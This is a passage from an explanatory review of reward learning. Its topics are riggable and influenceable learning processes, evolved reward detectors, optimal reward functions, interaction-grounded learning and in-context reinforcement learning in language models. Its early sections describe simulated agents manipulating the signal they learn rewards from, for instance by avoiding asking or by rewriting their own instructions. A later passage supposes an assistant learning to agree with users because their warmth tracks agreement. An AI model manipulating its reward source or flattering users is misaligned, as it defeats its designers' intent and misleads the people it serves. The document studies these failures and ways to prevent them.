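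They also simulated an agent that asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, and collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and considers both careers equally likely if it never asks. The comparison agent's reward function depends on which career its mother would name if asked, which the researchers treated as the correct answer.

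| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's correct reward | Comparison agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either may say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They will agree, but it doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother for an answer it already knows, because the answer counts only once the agent hears it. In the second, the agent avoids asking either parent and collects the money, since it gets more credit for being half a banker than for being a doctor. In the third, it asks its father because he is closer, and half the time he gives the wrong answer. This process is unriggable but influenceable. The problem disappears in the fourth case, where the process is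 uninfluenceable.

The agent can't detect these failures from its own estimate, which in the second and third cases is higher than the comparison agent's reward.

### Preventing manipulation of the signal

Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, an agent that maximises its estimated reward never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. The robot's trip to the lever is such a choice. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions. But the agent may still manipulate an unriggable process, as the chess program example shows, so ruling out manipulation requires an uninfluenceable one.

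One can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own instructions. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent instead has to maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned it on. The comparison agent in the simulation uses this method, and the fixed policy is to go straight to its mother.

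Under the equivalent rule for the lamp, the agent would go by the colour the lamp would have shown if the agent had not touched the switch. Setting the lamp to green would then only hide the evidence the agent needs, so it would do better to leave the switch alone, provided it can see the natural colour.

An uninfluenceable process can still teach the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* points out that "ask the infant" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" are both uninfluenceable. The designer also has to specify in advance the right source and what counts as asking it. This conflicts with letting people correct the agent while it runs, because Armstrong and colleagues expect any process that people can modify then to be riggable.

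Human preferences are a further difficulty because they may not fully exist before the agent asks about them. In the discussion of his essay, Armstrong argues that a question can reveal a preference, help people understand what they already want, or lead them to form a new preference, and that these effects can't be cleanly separated. An agent could manipulate people by leading them to form new preferences, but people also need this process to sort out preferences that are vague or contradictory. Armstrong therefore suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting for the sake of other benefits, and that researchers should look for ways to measure and limit it.

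## Agents evolved without a reward signal

The robot in the previous section could learn its task from levers or from its owner's answers, but artificial evolution can produce agents that never receive a reward or an instruction. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of agents whose inherited parameters differ at random. It lets each agent live in a simulated world, calculates a *fitness* score from what happens to the agent, and copies the agents with the highest scores, adding small random changes. The fitness score is the objective, but no agent perceives it.

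Selection can still produce a reward detector. Suppose one agent in a thousand inherits an attraction to red berries, which are nourishing, and agents with this attraction leave three times as many offspring as the others. After seven generations, the ratio of attracted agents to the rest is 2,187 to 999, so about 69% of the population has the attraction, even though none of these agents had to learn that red berries are nourishing.

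### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Each simulated organism inherited two networks. The *evaluation network*, which stayed fixed for life, converted what the organism sensed into a number rating how good its situation was. The *action network* selected the organism's actions and learned from changes in that number, so the organism became more likely to repeat an action in similar situations if the number had risen afterward. The evaluation network was therefore an internal critic, but no engineer had chosen what it should respond to.

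Selection acted on the evaluation network only through behaviour. An organism that rated danger highly would train itself to seek danger, and would probably leave few offspring. Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than populations that did only one. The weakness of learning alone is that an organism with a random evaluation network gets better at pursuing whatever that network rates highly, even if it is harmful.

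Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, add that the evaluation has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. An attraction to nuts, for example, is useless to an animal that can't crack them.

### Finding a goal without a reward input

Unlike Ackley and Littman's organisms, the agents in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* had no built-in evaluation network. They moved through a branching tree and saw each position as a greyscale image of 12 by 12 pixels. At each fork, an agent had to choose one of two branches, and between forks it had to wait. Any other action ended the attempt, and the agent could never go back. All the forks looked alike, so an agent needed memory to follow a particular route. A tree with two forks along each route had four end points, one of which was the goal.

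At the goal, a bright square appeared in the image. The algorithm added a reward to the agent's fitness score, but the agent's network received only the image. Each agent had four trials of 100 attempts, and the goal moved once per trial, at a random point between the 35th and 65th attempts. An agent that always took the same route would reach the goal about a quarter of the time. An agent that searched the end points one by one until it found the goal, kept returning there, and searched again after the goal moved would miss it only three or four times in 100 attempts.

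To manage this, an agent has to change its behaviour during its life. One network, the same for all agents, compressed each image into 16 numbers. A second network, different for each agent, used these numbers to choose actions, and its connections changed as the agent acted. If $x$ is the activity of the neuron that sends a signal and $y$ that of the neuron that receives it, the strength $w$ of the connection between them changed by

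$$\Delta w = m\,\alpha\,(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D).$$

The factor $m$ is the receiving neuron's input from *modulatory* neurons. When $m$ is 0, the connection doesn't change. If the sight of the square activates a modulatory neuron, for example, reaching the goal can change the agent's later choices even though the network receives no reward signal. Evolution set the constants in this rule, the initial strengths of the connections, and the arrangement of the neurons.

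After 200 generations of 600 agents, the method reached optimal performance in the small tree. It also performed optimally with 800 agents in a tree with eight end points, and it scored highly in a maze in the video game *Minecraft*. Three other methods for fast adaptation did worse in the small tree when their networks, too, received only the images. One of them, RL², performed optimally once it received the reward, its previous action and a signal for the end of an attempt. The researchers suspect that it mainly used the record of its own actions, so this result doesn't show that the reward input caused the improvement.

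The researchers then compared the activity of individual neurons at the goal and at other end points. In one network, four neurons were active when the square was visible and almost silent when it was not. Two others had positive activity in one case and negative activity in the other. These neurons work as inborn reward detectors.

Some of the evolved networks did not appear to have such neurons. But only the square distinguished the goal from the other end points, so any network that reliably returned to the goal must have registered the square somehow. It might have spread the information over many neurons, so a search for single reward neurons would miss it. One could test whether a network registers the square by showing it at a different end point and checking whether the agent returns there. If it did, that would also confirm that the agent had evolved to detect the square and not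 the reward itself.

### A penalty signal whose meaning has to evolve

The bright square marked the goal in every generation. In the simulation with black and white food from *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level Artificial General Intelligence*, the agent can eat or avoid the item in front of it. At any time, black food, white food, both or neither may be edible. Which colours are edible changes within the agent's lifetime, but the signals for right and wrong choices keep the same meaning.

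Correct choices activate a reward input and wrong choices activate a penalty input, but neither input has any meaning to the network at first. Agents lose health at every step, up to twice as fast when they choose wrongly, and their fitness depends on how long they survive. Selection therefore favours networks that change their behaviour in response to the penalty input.

The most accurate network was correct 88.4% of the time on average over ten tests. It was very simple: it used only one of its two colour inputs and did not use the reward input. It avoided food by default, and the penalty input stimulated the neuron for eating.

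The task was easier than an animal's because the agents received a penalty for avoiding edible food, whereas an animal that wrongly refuses a harmless mushroom gets no signal of its mistake. Good networks appeared in the first generation, and accuracy did not improve over the next thousand generations. Selection only had to pick out random networks that already worked, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a detector could develop gradually.

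Designers can also leave less for evolution to work out. In *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions*, two kinds of item swap roles with the seasons, and the designers supplied a signal of +1 for every desired action and −1 for every undesired one. Evolution shaped only how the network's connections changed in response to that signal.

### The optimal reward problem

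If evolution can supply an agent with a reward function, one can ask which reward function would serve the agent best. Singh and colleagues turned this into a search problem. Let $A$ be a learning agent, $r$ a candidate reward function and $P$ a distribution of environments. The agent spends a lifetime in an environment $E$ drawn from $P$, learning from the rewards that $r$ gives it. This produces a history $h$, which has a fitness $F(h)$. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

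$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E \rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,].$$

One of the candidate reward functions rewards whatever counts as fitness, so the optimal function can't do worse than that one. In both of the researchers' experiments, the best function they found did better.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, and these were the best ones for a lifetime of 10,000 steps:

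| State of the agent and the boxes | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
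| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening a box, even though this is only a means to eating. It also gives a larger reward for eating when both boxes are open. Agents with this function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so the agents practised opening them while they were empty and were ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents spent too little time eating. Rewarding a means can lead an agent to neglect the end, as happened with the agent that stayed at its instrumental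 goal. This search rejects reward functions that have this effect because it scores each one over an agent's whole lifetime.

The second experiment had a worm at the end of one of three corridors. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent could see it only on reaching it. The agent planned with a model that took its current observation to be all that mattered, so it could not keep track of which corridors it had already checked. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something it had not done recently:

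$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average. Their model predicted food where they had found it before, and they got stuck. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5 worms. Agents with the best reward function, in which $\beta_F$ was 0.147 and $\beta_c$ was 0.989, ate 408.7. With these weights, repeating an action in the same state after ten steps gives a reward of 0.89, about six times the reward for eating.

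The agent gains from this lopsided reward because of its limitations. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked could have done well when rewarded only for eating. The potentials of Ng and colleagues could not have helped, because they leave the best policy for a given reward unchanged, and this agent could not find that policy. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to want only as many descendants as possible, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating and sex.

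### Reward functions learned over many lifetimes

Trying out every candidate is practical only for very simple reward functions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh et al., 2020) replaces this search with a network that produces the rewards and improves gradually over many lifetimes. Only this network carries over between lifetimes, and each lifetime begins with a new agent that behaves at random and learns only from the network's rewards. The method then calculates how small changes to these rewards would have changed the agent's behaviour, and adjusts the network to raise the total task reward over the lifetime.

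One task had three objects. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The learned rewards encouraged the agent to try A, then C, and then return to A, and always discouraged it from visiting B. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key, which was worth nothing itself, before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned directly from the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned rewards came close to the best possible performance.

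In a third task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned rewards began to penalise the agent for choosing the object that was still better. This made its behaviour more varied, and it adapted quickly after the swap.

A learned reward function can also keep working when the agent that uses it changes. Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, so that left became right and up became down. The learned rewards still trained new agents, because they depended on what happened, not on which action the agent chose. They also worked for agents with additional diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. Two methods that pass on learned behaviour did badly when the controls changed. But when nothing changed, one of them did better than the learned rewards, because its agents could already perform the task at the start of each lifetime.

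These agents receive information that the agents in the branching tree did not. The reward network's input includes the task rewards that the agent has received so far, so the agent can learn during its lifetime what each object is worth.

### When an inherited reward becomes harmful

An inherited reward function reflects the conditions earlier generations lived in. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested what happens when those conditions change. His simulated creatures eat plants, reproduce and die in a continuous world that never restarts. They begin with a reward of 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each offspring, 0.3 for each coin and −1 for dying early. Coins are useless, but collecting them does little harm while they are rare. The population always survived when coins were supplied at a constant rate of 30 or fewer per ten seconds. It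 always died out at 50 or more, because the creatures spent their time collecting coins instead of eating and reproducing.

In the main test, the supply began at 10 coins per ten seconds and rose steadily past 100. Bailey varied what could change in response. In this simulation, genes determine the creatures' physical traits, such as size and lifespan, but not their rewards. The table shows the share of the 10 to 12 populations in each case that survived.

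| What could change | Coins increase slowly | Coins increase quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Genes | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour and genes | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and genes | 75% | 0% |

Learning alone only delayed the collapse, because the creatures still learned to collect the same reward. When rewards could change, each mother compared the reward she had received from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. If she had received more than expected from coins, her offspring inherited a slightly higher reward for coins, and if she had received less, they inherited a lower one.

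This rule alone would strengthen any habit, good or bad. Differences in reproduction correct this. Suppose mothers who collect many coins have two offspring each and raise the coin reward by $\beta$, while an equal number of mothers who collect few have three each and lower it by $\beta$. The average change among the offspring is then $(2\beta - 3\beta)/5 = -\beta/5$, so the coin reward falls from one generation to the next. In the populations that survived the quick increase without gene changes, it fell from 0.3 to about 0.04.

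Bailey also made the coins directly useful or harmful. When they provided energy and made reproduction more likely, all 12 populations survived and the coin reward rose to its maximum of 1. When they were poisonous, 75% of populations survived the weak poison and none survived the stronger one. But the weak poison increased slowly and the strong one quickly, so strength may not fully explain the difference. In another test, creatures that had never encountered coins learned to seek out the beneficial ones and continued to ignore the useless ones.

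In the tests with genes alone, the rewards stayed fixed, so these results don't show that ordinary evolution would fail to correct a harmful reward. The successful method also lets a mother pass on changes based on her own experience, which resembles upbringing more than genetic inheritance. The creatures could only adjust the weight of rewards that Bailey had already listed, so they could not come to value a new kind of event.

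An agent from the branching tree would be worse off after such a change. If the bright square stopped marking the goal, the agent couldn't tell from the images and would keep looking for the square, though its descendants could lose their attraction to it.

### Whether human reward is innate or acquired

People seem to inherit some rewards and acquire others, and philosophers disagree about which of these, if either, corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) traces the dispute to the demands that reward be both a simple signal the brain can learn from and what a person is ultimately trying to achieve.

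*Nativism* identifies reward with signals that certain stimuli trigger from birth, such as rich food, sex and bodily harm. This fits the first demand well. However, it implies that people pursue science or love only as a means to such signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal directly (*wireheading*). But people usually regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem and can resist it when they reflect on it.

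The *goal-based view*, which de Font-Reaulx associates with Juechems and Summerfield among others, identifies reward with reaching the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This fits the second demand but raises the question of where the goals come from. If people learn their goals, they need something to learn from, which on this view would have to be an earlier goal. Proving a theorem also seems to play a very different role in the mind from tasting sugar.

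The simulations with boxes and worms weaken one objection to nativism. They show that the best innate reward function can include rewards for handling objects and for exploring, not just for food. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that animals have such rewards. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploration leads to food. A scientist's curiosity could therefore be partly innate, and need not be a means to food or sex. But this doesn't answer the objection about wireheading, since someone could also trigger an innate curiosity signal artificially.

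Rigoli describes a process in which a means to a reward becomes an end in itself. Under the goal-based view, this process can partly answer the question about origins, but the first rewards must still be innate, so the answer combines the two views.

De Font-Reaulx favours a third view, which separates the two demands. On this view, reward signals are innate, but they are only evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this with vision, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is. A signal from a wireheading button would then be like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning what causes it. Similarly, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

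Ordinary reinforcement learning can still work on this view. Let $u(s,a,s')$ be the basic value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in $s'$, and let $o$ be the reward signal that the agent receives. The standard algorithm will learn the correct long-term values, at least when it stores a separate estimate for each situation, if the signal is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u(s,a,s').$$

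If basic value depends on eating healthily but the signal responds to sugar, the condition fails, and the algorithm learns the wrong values however long it runs. The agent then needs other evidence, such as the calorie count on the doughnut's label. But the label can correct the signal only for someone who already believes that calories matter to basic value, and de Font-Reaulx's proposal doesn't settle where the first such beliefs come from. He also defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. A person could therefore estimate basic value perfectly and still pursue things that don't help them survive or reproduce.

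## Feedback whose meaning is unknown

A learner that uses praise to work out which action is right has to know that praise means approval. Without that knowledge, it is like the gambler whose slot machines pay in tokens of unknown worth. An evolving population can discover what the feedback means because agents that guess wrong leave fewer offspring, but a single learner has only its own experience. For example, a smart speaker's owner might mutter one word when pleased and another when annoyed, without anyone having told the speaker which is which.

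*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies when a program can work out for itself what feedback means. Its examples include a robot that has to learn one person's hand gestures and a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals.

### Decoding the feedback

In each round, the learner observes a *context* $x$, such as a spoken request, and chooses one of $K$ actions. The latent reward $r$ is 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The learner receives a *feedback vector* $y$ instead of the reward. This vector is a list of numbers that might represent a sound, an image or a recording of brain activity.

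A *reward decoder* $\psi$ is a function that turns the feedback into an estimate of the reward between 0 and 1. The learner has to find a decoder and a policy together, because it can't judge a policy without a decoder. Let $V(\pi)$ be the share of rounds in which policy $\pi$ really succeeds, and $V(\pi,\psi)$ the average reward estimated by $\psi$ when the learner follows $\pi$.

The learner can't just look for the pair with the highest decoded reward. A decoder that outputs 1 for all feedback would get a perfect score with any policy. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the decoded reward of a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that usually fails, such as choosing at random:

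$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi).$$

The decoder that always outputs 1 now scores 0.

To see what this score measures, let $\psi_1$ be the decoder's average output after a success and $\psi_0$ its average output after a failure. A policy's decoded reward is then

$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\psi_1 + (1 - V(\pi))\,\psi_0 = \psi_0 + V(\pi)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

The same formula applies to the bad policy. Subtracting one from the other removes the separate $\psi_0$ and leaves

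$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

The first factor is the policy's true advantage over the bad policy, and the second is the quality of the decoder, which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a mediocre decoder outputs 0.8 on average after a success and 0.3 after a failure, so its quality is 0.5. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time has an average decoded reward of 0.6, and random choice, which succeeds 10% of the time, has 0.35. The difference is 0.25, which equals the true advantage (0.5) times the decoder's quality (0.5).

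The derivation uses the same $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ for both policies. This is correct only if the feedback depends only on the reward, an assumption called *conditional independence*. For example, the speaker's owner has to mutter the same word of annoyance whether the speaker played the wrong song or set the wrong alarm. If the assumption holds, any decoder with a quality above 0 ranks the policies that beat the bad one in the right order, although a poor decoder needs more data to do so.

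*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) addresses feedback that looks similar after success and failure, which makes the reward much harder to decode. Its method aims for conditional independence by searching for a decoder that leaves as little further information about the context and action as possible in the feedback once the decoded reward is known.

### Telling success from failure

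The score is also positive when both factors are negative. A learner could think the word for annoyance means pleasure, choose the actions that produce it, and get a positive score for failing.

Suppose the feedback separates success from failure perfectly, some policy always succeeds, and another always fails. If random choice succeeds with probability $p$, the maximum score is $1-p$ for the correct reading and $(0-p)(-1) = p$ for the reversed reading.

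| Task | Random choice succeeds | Best score, correct reading | Best score, reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, one right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Three actions, one right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two actions, one right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten actions, nine right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With ten actions and one right answer, the learner can identify success because it is rare under random choice but a suitable policy can produce it every time. With two actions, the two interpretations of the feedback score the same, so more data won't help. In the last row, the learner would confidently mistake failure for success and learn to fail.

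The second assumption of the method, *identifiability*, excludes these cases. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\psi^*$ the best decoder, it requires that

$$\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(\psi^*_1 - \psi^*_0) > V(\pi_{\text{bad}}).$$

A reversed reading can score at most the right-hand side. The learner can't check this condition from its observations, because they don't show how often random choice succeeds. Someone has to know in advance that most random actions fail.

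Even when the condition holds, a small sample may favour the reversed reading by chance. Xie and colleagues' algorithm for continuous learning therefore begins with a period of random actions. It then alternates between random actions, which improve the decoder, and actions chosen by the policy it has learned.

### Digits in place of rewards

Xie and colleagues tested the method with images of handwritten digits. The program received an image of a digit and had to name it by choosing one of ten actions. If it was right, it then received an image of a handwritten one, and if it was wrong, an image of a zero. Nobody told it that a one meant success. It learned from 60,000 random guesses, and the researchers repeated the experiment 16 times.

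The program then identified 82.2% of digits correctly. A program that was given the reward for each of its guesses reached 85.6%, and one that was given the correct label for every digit reached 90.6%. The first two programs' results varied between runs by more than the 3.4-point gap between them, so hiding the reward did little measurable harm here.

The task was easy in one respect, because there were only two kinds of feedback and they looked different. A program could have sorted the images into two groups without considering its own guesses, and would then have needed only to find out which group meant success.

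### Why sorting the feedback is not enough

Xie and colleagues prove that a learner can't succeed in general if it first sorts the feedback into groups by similarity, called *clustering*, and then treats some clusters as reward. Their proof uses ten versions of the digit task, numbered 0 to 9. In version 3, for example, a right answer produces an image of a three, and a wrong answer produces an image of one of the other nine digits, each equally likely.

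Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so a three appears in 10% of rounds. Each of the other digits appears in one ninth of the remaining 90%, which is also 10%. The same is true of all ten versions, so they all produce the same mix of images. A clustering method that looks only at the images therefore has to decode them the same way in every version. Whichever digit it rates lowest means success in one of the versions, and in that version the learner will train itself to give wrong answers.

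Interaction-grounded learning can tell the versions apart because it also uses what the learner did before each image appeared. In version 3, a policy that names every digit correctly produces a three every time. A seven appears only after wrong answers, as one of nine equally likely digits, so no policy can produce it in more than one ninth of rounds. A decoder that treats threes as success can therefore reach a score of 0.9, compared with at most about 0.01 for one that treats sevens as success.

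### Feedback that contains the action

Conditional independence often fails because people react to what the agent did as well as to whether it was right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that guesses which number a person is thinking of and displays its guess. A recording of the person's brain activity then reflects both the number they see and their judgement of whether it is right.

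A learner must assume something about the feedback. Suppose the feedback only repeats the context and the action, which together determine the reward. The feedback then contains everything needed to calculate the reward, but the learner already knew the context and the action. For any environment in which a method succeeds, there is another with the same observations but different rewards in which it fails. The learner is no better off than if the reward affected none of its observations.

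Their paper assumes that the feedback may depend on the reward and the action in any way, but not on the context. The 2021 method fails under this weaker assumption. In one example, the context is a number from 1 to 10, and the right action is to name it. The feedback is the number the learner named if it was wrong, and the next number up if it was right, with 1 following 10. The best policy and random guessing both produce every feedback number equally often, so the best policy scores 0 with any decoder. A policy that always answers 1 is right only 10% of the time, but it gets the feedback 1 the other 90%. With a decoder that treats 1 as success, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, where 0.1 is the rate for random guessing.

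The solution is to study each action separately. After answering 3, the learner sees a 4 if the context was 3 and a 3 otherwise, so the feedback varies with the context. The method looks for a decoder $\psi$ that uses the feedback and a predictor $f$ that uses the context, such that the two rise and fall together as much as possible. For a given action, let $\rho$ be the share of times it succeeds, and let the subscripts 1 and 0 again mark averages after success and failure. The covariance of the two, which measures how closely they move together, is

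$$\mathbb{E}[f\psi] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = \rho\,(1-\rho)\,(f_1 - f_0)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

The covariance is largest when both functions separate success from failure as sharply as possible. But it doesn't change if both are reversed, so the method finds two groups without identifying which is success. The learner again needs outside knowledge, this time for each action, for example that the action is wrong more often than right when chosen at random. If the decoder then classifies the feedback as success more than half the time, the learner reverses it.

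The researchers compared the two methods on classification tasks from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. The feedback was two unlabelled numbers, the learner's chosen action and the reward. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Datasets | Always the same answer | 2021 method | 2022 method | Reward visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 | 25.3% | 15.7% | 35.7% | 58.0% |
| The 83 with at least 70,000 examples | 22.6% | 11.9% | 50.1% | 58.4% |

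The older method did worse than giving the same answer every time. The new one needed a lot of data to come close to a learner that could see the reward, partly because it has to learn a separate decoder for each action.

They also simulated the number-guessing task with software based on real brain scans, using the numbers 7, 8 and 9. The 2021 method stayed at chance, about 33%. The 2022 method reached 89.1% when the feedback contained 1% noise and 64.3% when it contained 10%.

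### Feedback that differs between people

A single decoder for each action is not enough if people express satisfaction in different ways. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) addresses this problem in recommender systems. Its method uses each user's past behavior to learn how that user communicates.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) present such a method in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, with guarantees on how fast it learns. They assume the feedback may depend on the reward and the context, but not on the action. The learner first acts at random, then trains a model to infer from the context and the feedback which action it took.

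Suppose one of ten answers is right. If the feedback means success, the learner must have given that answer, so an accurate model assigns it probability 1. If the feedback means failure, each of the nine wrong answers has probability 1/9. The learner can therefore recognize success as the feedback that best narrows down which action it took. This works only if fewer than half of the actions succeed in each context, so it relies on the same asymmetry as the 2021 method.

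They tested the method on a harder version of the digit task. After a right answer, the program received an image of the next digit, and after a wrong answer, it received an image of the previous one. An image of a five therefore meant success if the program had been shown a four, and failure if it had been shown a six. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy, averaged over four runs.

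In a second test, the program had to choose the best of five answers to a question, and its only feedback was a written reply from a user. Its average reward rose as it learned. But the user was a language model that the researchers had instructed to sound satisfied or dissatisfied. Its replies are probably easier to interpret than those of real people, who may be polite about a bad answer or not reply at all.

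Xu and colleagues (2025) also studied feedback in natural language. Their guarantees assume that the learner has a reliable way to check the signal, according to *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

The 2026 paper extends the method to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation in which an assistant asks a question before making a booking. The user reacts only at the end. The learner first finds out which final situations it can reach reliably, then learns to decode the feedback in each.

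Longer tasks add a difficulty because in some final situations every action is equally good or bad. For example, a conversation may have gone so wrong that no last sentence can rescue it. The feedback then doesn't depend on the last action, so the learner can't tell whether the situation is hopeless or perfect. Without knowing this, it can't decide whether to avoid the situation or seek it out, so the designer has to specify the situation's value.

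In a simulated three-step task, the feedback was the reward in 70% of episodes and its opposite in the rest, depending on the context. The learner's average reward approached 0.7, out of a possible 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and movie booking dialogues, it reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong responses in these dialogues, including bookings with inaccurate details.

### Where food and praise break the assumptions

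An animal deciding whether to eat a plant has two options, and a random choice is right half the time, so the animal could not learn from this method alone whether nausea means success or failure. If it instead picks one of ten plants and nine are edible, the method would lead it to the poisonous one, as in the last row of the first table. A real rat avoids this mistake because it doesn't have to learn that nausea is bad.

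The feedback from food also depends on more than its benefit. It depends on the action, because a sweet berry and a starchy root feel different in the mouth and stomach even when they are equally nourishing. It also depends on the context, because the same berry feels different to a hungry animal than to a full one. Of these two, the 2022 method allows only dependence on the action, and the 2024 method allows only dependence on the context.

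The 2022 method also has a problem with food, because it treats each action separately and needs each one to succeed in some contexts and fail in others. If a mushroom is always poisonous, the animal has no successes to compare with its failures, so $\rho$ and the covariance are both 0 whatever the decoder.

All these methods also assume that the learner knows which round or episode its feedback belongs to, but with a slow-acting poison it often does not.

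Human praise fits the assumptions better, at least in simple cases. Xie and colleagues consider conditional independence reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has personal words for approval and disapproval. But some of the people who trained virtual dogs praised certain wrong moves along with the right ones, so their feedback depended on more than success. Their praise also became weaker over time, while the 2021 method assumes the environment stays the same. If a teacher sets easy tasks, a pupil who usually succeeds by guessing might learn to read praise as criticism.

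A more basic difficulty is that praise may track something other than success. Suppose a user is warm whenever an assistant agrees with them and cool whenever it doesn't, whether or not the assistant is right. The methods look for a distinction in the feedback that the learner can control by fitting its actions to the context. The learner can control the user's warmth by agreeing with whatever the user says, so it would probably interpret warmth as success and learn to agree, and nothing it observed would reveal the mistake.

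### Reward numbers in a language model's prompt

A language model learns from its training text that praise and high scores are good, so it doesn't have to infer what this feedback means. It is less clear whether it can use a score to improve. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and each new prompt contains its earlier attempts and their rewards. Its parameters stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the prompt.

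Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that language models can learn from rewards in this way. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and also scored each step from 0 to 3. The researchers alternately prompted it to try something new and to give its best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts. After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the problems. When it made each attempt without seeing earlier ones, it solved 49%.

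Performance fell when the researchers withheld the rewards. However, the comparison they emphasize most also changed the instructions. The model without rewards was asked only for something new, not to build on good attempts, and this difference might explain part of the drop.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated the effect of rewards from the effect of seeing earlier attempts. They gave models true, reversed, random or no rewards on programming problems and in a text-based game about science experiments. In all four conditions, a model that saw its earlier attempts did better than one that saw nothing, and the learning curves were nearly the same. Even with reversed rewards, when the worst attempts received the highest rewards, the model kept most of its improvement.

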